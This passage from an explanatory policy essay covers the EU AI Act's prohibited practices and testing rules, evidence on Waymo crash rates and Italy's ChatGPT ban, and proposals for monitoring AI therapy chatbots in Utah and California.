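*Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), an academic chapter, divides the prohibitions into absolute and relative ones and describes their scope as limited. Some have substantial exceptions. For example, a country may let its police use live facial recognition to find a missing person or prevent a terrorist attack, normally with prior approval from a court or an independent authority.

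The rule on emotions bans the sale and use of systems for inferring people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Emotion recognition is legal in other settings, such as shops, but counts as high-risk, so it will have to meet extra requirements from December 2027. The Illinois ban on AI therapy is stricter about medical uses, since it forbids therapists to let AI detect a client's emotions.

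The two newest prohibitions clearly allow some technical work. According to the recitals, or explanatory notes, in the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), developers may still build the technical ability to generate and alter images. Where national law provides a defense, evaluators may also try to make a system produce child sexual abuse material to check its compliance. Such tests measure how well safeguards prevent the forbidden act, not whether the act itself is safe.

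### What developers may still test

Under Article 2, the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system goes on the market or into service, although other EU law still does. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes in its memo *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* that this exclusion covers practices the Act would otherwise prohibit. A developer can therefore test an emotion reader on recorded faces, or on volunteers in a laboratory, even if the system is designed for offices.

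The exclusion does not cover real-world testing, which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. A trial on employees at their desks would count, even if nobody saw the results. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) also reports this limit on the exclusion from the Commission's guidelines.

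The Act's separate exclusion for systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research is less clear, because it doesn't mention real-world testing. A university might argue that it can study emotion recognition in a real office if the system has no other purpose. That argument wouldn't help a company that hoped to sell the system, and the university would still have to satisfy data protection law and any ethics committee.

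Article 60 allows real-world testing of high-risk systems before release. The developer submits a plan to the national authority that supervises the market. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law requires explicit approval. A test can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time, and people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

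According to the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*, developers testing AI for law enforcement do not need people's consent if asking for it would prevent the test. The test must then have no negative effect on the people involved, and the developer must delete their data afterward. These safeguards would not satisfy someone who objects to police surveillance on principle, because the surveillance still takes place.

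Article 60 applies "without prejudice to the prohibitions under Article 5", so an approved testing plan does not make a prohibited practice legal. A developer could use such a plan to test emotion recognition on consenting shoppers, but not on consenting employees unless the purpose was medical or safety-related.

### Whether a prohibited practice can enter a sandbox

Article 57, which governs the EU's regulatory sandboxes, has no such clause. The developer and a national authority agree on a plan, which can include testing in real-world conditions. The developer remains liable for any damage it causes, but if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, authorities may not fine it for infringing the AI Act. Article 5 is part of the Act, so this wording seems to protect a developer who tests a prohibited practice with the authority's agreement.

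Another argument for allowing such a test comes from the Act's definitions. Article 5 prohibits placing certain systems on the market, putting them into service and using them. Real-world testing that meets the conditions of Article 57 or 60 does not count as either of the first two. The Commission's guidelines interpret "use" as use after one of those steps, though *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines are non-binding. On this reading, a supervised test before release would never be a prohibited practice.

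This reading is too broad, because it would apply equally to tests under Article 60, and that article's reference to the prohibitions would then have no effect. Article 76 also requires authorities to check that real-world tests inside a sandbox comply with Article 60. It lets them relax some conditions, such as the time limit, but not the reference to the prohibitions. Protection from fines isn't permission either, because the authority can still suspend a test that threatens fundamental rights.

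The better interpretation is that a developer may work on a prohibited system in the laboratory, with or without a sandbox, but may not try it on people in the prohibited setting. Published legal analysis also treats the prohibitions as binding during real-world tests. The doubts it raises about Article 57 concern other matters, such as whether protection from fines means much when most of the Act's duties begin only at release.

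A sandbox could still help with borderline cases. For example, a company that wants to detect stress in crane operators could ask the authority whether its system qualifies for the safety exception and, if it does, test it under supervision.

### The delay in national sandboxes

Every EU member state was supposed to have a sandbox running, or take part in another country's, by August 2, 2026, but the July amendment moved the deadline to August 2, 2027. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, Marcelin's briefing for the European Parliament, cites an August 2025 count in which only Spain's was running, five countries were setting one up, and 16 had not communicated any plans. Spain's opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. When negotiators agreed on the delay in May 2026, the 27 member states still had only one operational sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*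 (2026).

The sandboxes may also publish less than researchers would like. Authorities must publish annual reports, or at least abstracts of them. The exit report on an individual project becomes public only if both the developer and the authority agree, so a developer whose system performed badly could keep the details private.

The amendment also created Article 60a, which covers AI in cars, aircraft, trains, ships and some other products. Member states may allow real-world tests of such systems, including driverless cars, outside sandboxes after notifying the Commission of the national frameworks that govern the tests. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*, the new provisions on real-world testing and sandboxes became applicable on August 2, 2026.

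*Article 60a* borrows many of Article 60's safeguards but omits the requirement that people can reverse the system's decisions, which would make little sense for a decision to brake a car. It also omits the paragraph that preserves the prohibitions, but this probably matters little in practice. The most likely overlap with the prohibitions is a system that monitors a truck driver's mood, and its developer could usually rely on the safety exception.

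### Bans that mix principle with doubtful facts

Critics can point out that many bans supposedly based on principle also depend on facts. Recital 44 of the AI Act cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition, including its limited reliability and differences in how people express emotion across cultures. It also gives reasons that don't depend on accuracy, namely that the systems are intrusive and that employers and schools have power over the people they would monitor.

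*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett and colleagues, 2019), a review by psychologists, supports the doubts about accuracy. It found that facial movements are an unreliable guide to emotion, because angry people often don't scowl and people often scowl for other reasons. But a system that also used voice, posture and context might do better. If the ban rests partly on the claim that emotion recognition doesn't work, critics can fairly ask why the ban's supporters should be able to prevent tests of that claim.

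Supporters can reply that each reason is enough by itself. A system that fails will report contented workers as resentful, while one that works will reveal things to the employer that workers are entitled to keep private. Researchers can also settle the dispute about accuracy without monitoring employees, since the Act allows laboratory tests, medical uses and trials on consenting shoppers.

The exceptions are harder to explain, because preventing accidents wouldn't excuse reading a worker's emotions if doing so were always wrong. A supporter of the ban could say that monitoring a worker for her own safety is a different act from monitoring her performance. But someone still has to show that the monitoring makes her safer, and a trial is a good way to do that. Evidence should therefore influence how wide the exceptions are, even if it could never justify letting managers track their staff's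 moods. The ban on nudification avoids this difficulty because a more convincing picture does more harm.

### How new evidence could change the prohibited list

Each year the European Commission must assess whether the list of prohibited practices needs amending. It missed the first deadline, in August 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*), and completed the review in May 2026. It consulted member states, received 547 responses to a public consultation and examined 3,791 incidents in a database run by the OECD. About 30% of the incidents warranted closer analysis, and roughly two-thirds of those concerned practices that Article 5 prohibited or might need to prohibit.

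The review identified one clear gap in the existing prohibitions, which did not cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Legislators filled the gap through the July amendment, which they were already negotiating. The list of prohibitions can therefore change quickly when there is both evidence of harm and political support.

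Using evidence to get a prohibition removed would be much harder. The Act requires a review of whether the list of prohibited uses needs amendment, which could include deleting an entry. But the Commission will consider a change only if a harmful practice isn't on the list and other EU laws don't deal with it adequately, and both conditions concern additions. The Commission can remove a use from the list of high-risk systems by itself if it shows that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removal wouldn't reduce overall protection, but the Parliament and the Council would have to pass a new law to remove a prohibition.

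The sources of evidence also favor adding to the list of prohibited practices, because incident databases record only harm. The Commission expects sandboxes to provide evidence for future reviews, but if sandboxes can't include prohibited practices, they will mostly reveal unclear boundaries and harmful uses that the list doesn't yet cover.

Supporters of wider bans can also struggle to provide evidence. Several respondents asked the Commission to prohibit emotion recognition in sensitive areas such as migration. It declined for now, citing a lack of empirical evidence that the high-risk rules would fail to protect people's rights. There could hardly have been any, because those rules did not yet apply.

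The Commission also chose to wait for evidence about therapy chatbots, which one member state and several respondents were concerned about. It thought the most harmful ones might already fall under the prohibitions on manipulation and exploiting vulnerabilities, and that those intended to treat a mental health condition would generally have to meet the EU's medical device rules. The rest remain legal while the Commission monitors them.

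## Learn from places where the use is legal

Officials in a state that bans AI therapy can watch what happens in a neighboring state where it's legal, without running their own experiment or needing a research exemption or waiver. They may learn from far more people than a trial or pilot could enroll. US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis made a famous version of this argument in 1932, when he wrote that a single state could try new policies without risk to the rest of the country.

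Places are hard to compare because they differ in more than their laws. The state with the ban may also have more therapists, younger residents or a better crisis line, and any of these could explain why its people do better or worse.

### How to compare two states

Difference-in-differences deals with part of this problem by comparing changes instead of levels. Suppose one state bans AI therapy and another does not. Researchers would count emergency visits for mental health crises per 100,000 residents in each state in the year before the ban and the year after.

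| Invented example | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with a ban | 50 | 52 | +2 |
| State without a ban | 48 | 55 | +7 |

Difference-in-differences uses all four numbers to compare the change in each state. Visits rose by 2 with the ban and by 7 without it, so the estimated effect of the ban is 2 − 7 = −5, or five fewer visits per 100,000 people. Looking only at the first state would suggest that the ban had failed, because visits rose there. Comparing the two states only in the second year would put the effect at 3 fewer visits, because that comparison ignores the 2 more visits the first state started with.

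This calculation assumes that without the ban, visits in the first state would also have risen by 7, from 50 to 57. Economists call this the *parallel trends* assumption. The two states can have different rates, as long as those rates would have changed by the same amount without the ban.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the ban, so researchers check the assumption indirectly. They first compare trends from earlier years. If visits had been rising by 1 a year in the first state and by 4 a year in the second, a difference of 3 would be expected anyway, so the ban could account for only 2 of the 5 visits. They can also repeat the calculation for something a ban on AI therapy could not affect, such as visits for broken bones. An apparent effect on those visits would suggest that hospitals in one state had changed how they count patients.

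These checks can't rule out a coincidence, such as a crisis center that opened in the same month. Legislatures may also pass a ban after an unusually bad year, when the numbers would probably have improved anyway, or hire more school counselors in the same session. Adding states to each side of the comparison makes it less likely that one such event explains the whole result.

### Waymo's record in the cities that allow it

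Driverless cars are the most complete example of learning from other places, because some American cities have had them for years while others keep them out. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Most of the research compares Waymo's crashes per mile with those of human drivers in the same area, rather than using difference-in-differences, so differences between cities matter only when someone applies the result elsewhere.

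*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), published in a peer-reviewed journal, compares Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million miles with those of human drivers. Of the eleven crash types studied, collisions between vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer of these crashes with injuries than human drivers (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%). One of the researchers, Trent Victor, is Waymo's senior director of safety science.

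Waymo has since published figures up to June 2026, covering 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. Its cars had about 3 of these more serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. A count that low depends partly on luck. But even if the cars' true rate would normally produce nine such crashes, about the most that is plausible after seeing three, the reduction would still be about 85%.

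The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, has checked the claim independently. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the crash reports that federal rules require from driverless car companies. These include scrapes that no ordinary driver would report, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers (95% confidence interval, 60% to 75%). Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent.

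Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, though the Austin figure comes from just two Waymo crashes. Some of Waymo's advantage on injuries arose because nearly half of its cars in these crashes had nobody inside.

How much safer the cars look depends heavily on which human drivers they are compared with. The table compares Waymo's own rates with two estimates of the human rate, all in injury crashes per million miles. The periods differ, so the comparison is rough.

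| Area | Waymo's cars, according to Waymo | Human drivers, according to Waymo | Human drivers, according to Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 |

Waymo raises the human figures to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers never report. That adjustment alone would explain nearly all of the gap between the two human rates in Phoenix and Los Angeles. In San Francisco the two rates differ by a factor of five. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of a city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including suburbs. Even against the lower human rates, Waymo's cars would have had 47% to 63% fewer injury crashes. We can therefore be confident that Waymo's cars had fewer injury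 crashes than human drivers in these four places, but not about how many fewer.

Insurance claims support the same conclusion, and they don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers overall and 90% lower than for people driving new cars with modern safety features.

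All of this concerns Waymo, the only company that publishes enough mileage data for anyone to calculate a crash rate. Federal rules require driverless car companies to report crashes but not miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which it can do for every company that files reports, but this can't show how often any company's cars crash. If a city allowed all driverless cars because of Waymo's record, it would also be admitting companies whose crash rates nobody outside them knows.

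A low crash rate also does not show that a city's streets have become safer. Streetsblog NYC (2026) objected that Waymo's cars have not replaced the dangerous trips people already make. A difference-in-differences study could in principle settle this by comparing changes in total crashes between cities with and without driverless service, but it would not detect an effect yet. In the places and years that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers covered about 222 billion miles, or roughly 4,400 for every mile a driverless Waymo covered. Even if the Waymos had never crashed, the effect on total crashes would have been too small to distinguish from ordinary year-to-year variation.

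### How New York and Massachusetts have received the data

New York does not allow driverless service. New York City let Waymo test eight cars, with a driver behind the wheel and no passengers, from August 2025 until the permit expired in March 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew her support for a bill that would have let the company operate in the rest of the state. Almost all the safety evidence available to New Yorkers therefore comes from elsewhere.

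In July 2026 the advocacy group Open Plans and a Hunter College transportation program led by Sam Schwartz, a former city traffic commissioner, used that evidence against Waymo. *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026) describes their argument. New York's taxi and ride-hail drivers are professionals, so the researchers thought comparing Waymo with them was fairer than comparing it with all drivers. In that comparison, Waymo's cars had 1.5 times the professional drivers' rate of crashes causing death or serious injury.

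The figure came from 3 Waymo crashes nationwide and 16 crashes by the city's for-hire cars. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, looked up one of the three. An empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when a human driver hit the line of stopped cars at 98 miles per hour, killing someone in another car, which then bumped the Waymo. Without that crash, the two rates would have been equal. Removing it from Waymo's total while leaving similarly unlucky crashes in the for-hire cars' total would be unfair, but a conclusion that depends on one crash is a weak basis for policy.

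The researchers soon retracted the comparison, citing discrepancies in the city's data on for-hire crashes. Their revised version reversed the result, finding that Waymo's cars had 62% fewer crashes with injuries than New York's for-hire cars and 87% fewer with a serious injury or death (Nessen, 2026, *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*).

The revised comparison is more favorable to Waymo, but it still compares cars driving in Phoenix and Los Angeles with drivers working in New York. When the result was unfavorable, Waymo's spokesperson warned against applying its safety record in one place to another, and that warning applies equally to the favorable result. Waymo also acknowledges that its cities get no appreciable snow, so neither its record nor its human benchmark covers driving in snow. New York or Boston could accept the evidence about dry streets and still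 ask for evidence about winter driving, which the company could begin to gather locally with a driver on board.

Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now calls Waymo's safety record "encouraging" but says more miles in more conditions are needed. It also recommends licensing companies only after they compare their records with those of professional drivers. Waymo says no public data source would allow that comparison across a wide range of crashes. New York could fill this gap more easily than most cities because its Taxi and Limousine Commission already collects data on for-hire vehicles, but the retraction suggests the city would first have to reconcile its own records.

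Better evidence has narrowed the argument about safety without ending the opposition. Schwartz told Nessen that he felt completely safe in Waymo's cars and expects them to prove safer than professional drivers. He still worries about congestion, hackers and whether ten competing companies would all obey the speed limit as Waymo does. Bhairavi Desai, who leads the city's Taxi Workers Alliance, worries that driving jobs will disappear, and better safety results don't address that concern, just as they don't for therapists' jobs in Illinois. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, attributes the company's exclusion to the mayor, the taxi lobby and labor unions.

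Massachusetts followed a similar course. In October 2026 several groups warned a legislative committee about the economic and safety risks of driverless cars, as Petersen (2026) reported in *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo*. The next month Governor Maura Healey's administration shelved its driverless-car proposal after labor leaders objected, according to *Maura Healey drops driverless-car plan after labor pushback* (Bennett, 2026).

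### Italy's month without ChatGPT

A sudden ban can serve as an experiment. On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, citing privacy, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT, and OpenAI cut off access from the country. It restored access about four weeks later. Hardly anyone had expected the ban, so people had no time to prepare, and researchers could compare Italy with neighboring countries.

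Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and publish code, to compare more than 8,000 users in Italy and other European countries before and after the ban. The Italians' output, measured by how often they released software, fell by about half over the first two business days and then recovered. Their total activity on the site did not change systematically.

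The two economists also looked for attempts to get around the ban. They found that Italians showed more interest in virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, and that use of encrypted routing rose. If many programmers were back on ChatGPT within days, the quick recovery is weak evidence of how well they could work without it.

The findings changed with more data. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later version covering more than 36,000 users, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced programmers became about 10% *more* likely to produce something in the two business days after the ban, while experienced ones did worse at routine tasks. They call their evidence on VPNs "tentative".

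*Beyond Code* (2025) examined the same ban week by week, with France and Portugal as the comparison, and followed programmers through both the start and the lifting of the ban. An effect that appears when access stops and disappears when it returns is less likely to be a coincidence. The study concluded that access to ChatGPT raised productivity by 6.4% and that beginners gained most, which conflicts with the finding that beginners did better without it. The two findings cover different periods, two days and several weeks, and a beginner may work faster for a day or two without a distracting tool but be less productive without it over a month. The researchers also warn that programmers in the three countries may differ in ways that bias the result.

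The first results on the Italian ban appeared within weeks, which is encouraging. Who benefited is less certain, because studies of the same ban and website reached different answers, largely by choosing different groups, measures and periods. Researchers studying a ban on AI therapy would have similar choices, which is another reason to publish an analysis plan in advance.

### What a study of the therapy bans would need

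Apparently no one has published a study of how people's mental health changed after the Illinois or Nevada ban. Both laws have been in force for more than a year, and the five states that later passed bans can serve as comparisons for the period before their own bans began. They are probably a better match than states chosen at random, because their legislatures had similar concerns.

Researchers could use emergency department records, calls to the 988 crisis line, insurance claims for therapy and antidepressants, and eventually death certificates. They would also need to know how many people in each state used AI for emotional support before and after the ban, and which products they used. Without those figures, if a ban had no effect on health outcomes, researchers could not tell whether it had failed to reduce use or the use had been harmless.

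Statewide totals will probably be too coarse in any case, because a ban could do an app's former users a good deal of harm or good without visibly changing the totals. The invented state from earlier has 50 crisis visits a year per 100,000 people. If the ban takes a therapy app away from 500 of every 100,000, and those 500 have only the average risk, they would account for a quarter of one visit a year. For the ban to produce the estimated effect of five fewer visits, they would need to have 20 times the average risk, and the ban would need to prevent every one of their crises.

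A sharper study would recruit people who use the same app in a state about to ban it and in a neighboring state where it will stay legal, measure their symptoms, and measure them again some months after the app withdraws from the first state. The difference between the two groups' changes would show what losing the app did to people who relied on it. The study has to begin before the ban, because a company loses touch with its customers when it leaves. Illinois's law took effect on the day the governor signed it, which left no time for such a study. A legislature that wants to measure the effects of its ban could set the starting date six months ahead and pay for a survey in the meantime.

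### What blurs the comparison

The biggest problem for any such study is that people in Illinois can still use general chatbots, even without a VPN. Suppose 10% of adults confide in a chatbot in a state without a ban and 9% do in a state with one. The study would then be comparing two populations with nearly the same chatbot use, and a result near zero would provide almost no evidence about whether chatbots are safe.

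Switching could even reverse the result. If therapy apps do some harm and general chatbots do more, a ban that moves people from the apps to general chatbots would make them worse off. The study would have measured the difference between two kinds of chatbot, but a careless reader might take it as proof that the apps had been helping.

Companies can also change what they sell in each state. *An Illinois AI therapy ban* (2025), a researcher's blog post, suggests that companies could present some therapy products as self-help or education, and that a spiritual or astrological adviser could pursue the same goals as a therapist without being covered by the act. A company might offer its full product in one state and a more cautious version in another. If too many states banned the product, the company might leave the country, and the comparison states would lose the product too. Researchers would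 need a record of which version was available in each state and when. Waymo's studies largely avoid this problem because a car's location is always known and one company runs the whole fleet.

Self-selection can bias the results here, as it did in Utah's pilot, because early users may differ from later ones. A difference-in-differences comparison between states avoids this problem if it counts everyone, users or not, but small effects are then too diluted to detect. Following only the users makes those effects detectable again, but the result applies to people like them.

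Health systems differ as well. A chatbot may do some good in a rural county where the alternative is no help at all, and do harm in a city where it keeps people from a therapist they could have seen. Neither result would carry over to the other place. The best response is to study several permissive states and see whether the results vary with something measurable, such as therapists per person. If they do, a state with a ban can use the results from the places most like it. The driverless car data already allow a crude version of this comparison, since Waymo's injury rate varied much less between cities than its estimates of the human rate did.

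### Who takes the risk

Learning from other places relies on people there being exposed to an untested product, and most of them never agreed to take part in a study. Residents of Phoenix shared their streets with driverless cars for years while New York waited for the results. Unlike participants in a trial, pedestrians in Phoenix had not signed a consent form and had no staff watching over them.

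A supporter of the ban can answer that the permissive state would have allowed the use anyway. That is fair as long as the state with the ban does nothing to encourage the exposure. But the approach depends on other places being less cautious. If every state followed Illinois, there would be none left to learn from, and each new ban weakens the comparison a little.

Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told Marketplace (2025) that she would prefer federal regulation to a patchwork of state laws because it would be more uniform and more specific. A uniform rule would be simpler for patients and companies, but it would also remove the differences between states that researchers need. Congress could keep some of those differences for a time by having the rule take effect in different states on different dates, in an order drawn by lot. Researchers could then compare states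 that had the rule with states that did not have it yet, without politics having decided which states went first.

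## Do not ban, and monitor use instead

Studies that compare states need some states to leave AI therapy legal. Opponents of the bans think leaving it legal is the better policy anyway. They would let people use the products, require companies to explain what they are selling and how they keep it safe, and act against any product that turned out to have a bad record. Evidence would come from ordinary use, by more people than any trial or pilot could include.

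### The case against a ban

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, criticized the Illinois ban within two weeks of its signing. *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain* (Rinehart, 2025) reported that the therapy chatbot Ash was already turning away users in the state. Rinehart called the use of ChatGPT as a therapist "a regulatory blind spot" because OpenAI does not market it for that use. He also thought the governor was mixing safety with "economic protectionism" by seeking to protect jobs. As an alternative, he pointed to Utah, which regulates such chatbots without banning them.

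Rinehart's complaint is about enforcement and motive, but his example also supports the argument that bans can reduce evidence about safety. Auditors of Ash can no longer study new conversations with Illinois residents, and nobody asks residents who switch to a general chatbot to fill in a depression questionnaire when they start and again two months later.

The other main argument concerns people who have no therapist. Nearly a third of Californians live where there are too few mental health providers, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, a press release in favor of restrictions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026) partly attributes chatbot use to "an overburdened mental health care system". Both sides accept that care is in short supply. Opponents of a ban can argue that,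 for people who can't get care, it is fair to compare a therapy app with no help or a general chatbot, rather than with a good therapist. Researchers use the term *marginal risk* for the harm a technology adds to what people would face without it. If someone would otherwise confide in ChatGPT, a purpose-built app might add very little risk, or even reduce it.

The case for permitting AI therapy in order to learn about it depends on how well its use is monitored. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and no state banned AI therapy until July 2025. Many people used chatbots for emotional support during those years, yet legislators could still say, with some justification, that nobody had shown the products to be safe. The many conversations people have with chatbots become evidence only if someone counts the users, follows them up and publishes the results.

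### Utah's law on mental health chatbots

The Utah Legislature's *H.B. 452* (2025) permits mental health chatbots and sets rules for the companies that supply them. The law applies where a reasonable person would believe the chatbot can provide therapy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*. The chatbot must disclose that it is an AI before a person first uses it, after seven days without use, and whenever the person asks, according to the National Law Review. Companies may not sell or share users' identifiable health information, or use what users type to choose which products to advertise to them. The National Law Review puts the maximum fine at $2,500 per violation, a quarter of the maximum in Illinois.

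Under the law, a company accused of a violation can also escape liability if it had written a safety policy, filed it with the state, and was following it at the time. The policy has to describe how licensed professionals helped develop the chatbot and how the company regularly tests it and prevents discrimination. The statute also calls for a way for users to report harmful conversations, and for testing to ensure that the chatbot is no riskier than therapy with a licensed professional.

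A company could show convincingly that it had met that last standard only by comparing its chatbot with human therapists, but Utah doesn't ask to see such a comparison. To file a policy, a company supplies its name and address, the chatbot's name, the policy and a fee, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. It may add "any other documentation the supplier elects to provide". The state therefore learns how a company plans to look for harm, but not what the company has found. Doctronic must report to Utah every month on its prescription renewals, which gives the state more safety data than this filing requires from a company whose chatbot counsels people with depression.

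Utah's law may have the same gap as Illinois's. A company that sells a general chatbot can argue that no reasonable person would take it for a therapist, even if thousands of people use it as one. The law's protections would then cover specialized apps but not the products with the most users.

### Why California's governor vetoed a ban

California nearly joined the states with bans. Senator Padilla's SB 903 passed the Senate by 40 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 74 to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30, 2026.

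The bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), would have prohibited anyone from advertising psychotherapy delivered by a companion chatbot. It would also have barred AI in psychotherapy services from making therapeutic decisions, detecting emotions or judging how urgently someone needed care unless a licensed professional reviewed and approved the result. The same rule covered therapeutic conversation, except by systems that the FDA had approved or cleared for that use and that complied with federal health privacy law. The exception would have let developers use evidence to get a system permitted, an option that Illinois's act lacks, although the FDA had said earlier in the year that it had not authorized any AI chatbot.

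*California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Azra Bihorac, Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that Newsom objected in his veto message to the breadth of the restrictions, including the requirement that a professional directly approve routine screening decisions. The bill would have let AI give a patient a standard questionnaire and add up the score, but would have required a professional to approve any conclusion about what the patient needed. Newsom invited further work on protecting professional judgment without the full set of requirements. ATA Action, the telehealth lobby that supported the Illinois research exemption, had also opposed the bill unless legislators amended it.

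According to Bihorac, the objection in the message is that the bill went too far. This is a narrower position than Rinehart's, and one can hold it without believing that AI therapy is safe or that wider use is the way to find out. Newsom had made a similar argument in 2025 against a bill on children's access to chatbots, which he said "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" for minors (Newsday, 2025).

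He has been more willing to sign bills that require companies to check and disclose. SB 1119, signed in September 2026, requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots and lets children sue if violations cause them actual harm, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). California also regulates AI in the clinic. Bihorac notes that another new law, AB 1979, bars AI from independently performing work reserved for licensed clinicians.

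An earlier California law, SB 243, comes closest to monitoring. It requires chatbots to follow safety rules when users show signs of distress or suicidal thoughts, and companies must report how they handle these situations, according to StateScoop's *Newsom vetoes AI safety bill aimed at companion chatbots*. StateScoop dates the reporting to 2026, when the law took effect, but under the signed act the annual reports start in July 2027. They will include the number of times a company referred users to a crisis service. That number will be hard to interpret, because an increase could mean that the company had more users, that its users were more unwell, or that it had become better at noticing distress.

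### What OpenAI's figures measure

Companies have already published some figures voluntarily. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week.

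The news that a million ChatGPT users are suicidal is based on what people told the chatbot, so it doesn't show how the chatbot affected them. Some would have been planning suicide even without ChatGPT. The US National Survey on Drug Use and Health found that 3.7 million American adults, or about 1.4%, made a suicide plan in 2023. If each of them was in that state for five or six weeks of the year, about 0.15% would be in it during any given week, which is close to the share of ChatGPT users in the news. The two groups differ in age and country, and many people would never tell a chatbot, so the match is partly luck. But it shows that a figure of this size could arise even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. It could also arise if ChatGPT had made some people worse and talked others out of suicide.

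The estimate also depends on the system that detects the signs. OpenAI warned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the figures significantly. If next year's figure is 0.20%, readers won't be able to tell whether more users are suicidal or the detector has improved, unless the company runs both versions of the detector on the same conversations.

OpenAI also had clinicians grade its models' replies. They found 52% fewer undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm from an updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. Such grades help in choosing between models, but expert grading has limits, and the grades do not show what happened to the people who received the answers.

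Reassuring figures have the same weakness. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (June 2025) found that 2.9% of conversations with its model Claude were of this emotional kind, and that people tended to sound slightly more positive by the end. Anthropic cautioned that this didn't show a lasting benefit. Someone can sound more cheerful at the end of a conversation and still be lonelier after six months of them.

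### What monitoring would need

Monitoring first requires a system for reporting incidents, but nobody has established precise standards for which companies must report harm from AI, what counts as harm, and whom they must tell. A state could begin with reports of deaths, suicide attempts, hospital admissions and conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm. Most cases would still go unreported. Doctors have had systems for reporting adverse drug reactions for decades, yet *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. A therapy app may have no doctor to report harm, and users who die can't report it themselves.

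Reports also mean little without a count of users. Suppose an app with 4 million users has 40 reports of serious harm in a year, and another with 100,000 users has 10. The second app has fewer reports but a rate ten times as high, at 100 per million users compared with 10. Federal crash reports on driverless cars have the same problem because they don't include mileage. For chatbots, the number of accounts would be a start, but hours of use would be better, since someone who opens an app once has had little exposure to it. Companies have these numbers but seldom publish them. In 2024, an index that scored 14 large AI companies on transparency found them least open about how people used their models after release.

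Outside researchers need access too, because a company decides what to look for in its own logs. Many leading developers' terms of service can discourage independent testing. A researcher who tries to make a chatbot give a suicidal user dangerous advice may be breaking those terms, and risks losing their account or being sued. In 2024, about 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbor, or legal protection for people who test in good faith and disclose problems responsibly. A safe harbor would protect tests with invented users, but studying real conversations is harder because what people say in therapy is so private. Companies could let approved researchers analyze the records on company computers and take away only totals.

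The hardest requirement is telling cause from coincidence. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If an app had 10 million American users at average risk, about 1,400 of them would die by suicide each year, or 27 a week, even if the app had no effect on their risk. Some would have used it the day before they died. Each of these deaths might leave a distressing transcript and lead to a lawsuit, but none would show by itself that the app had raised the risk.

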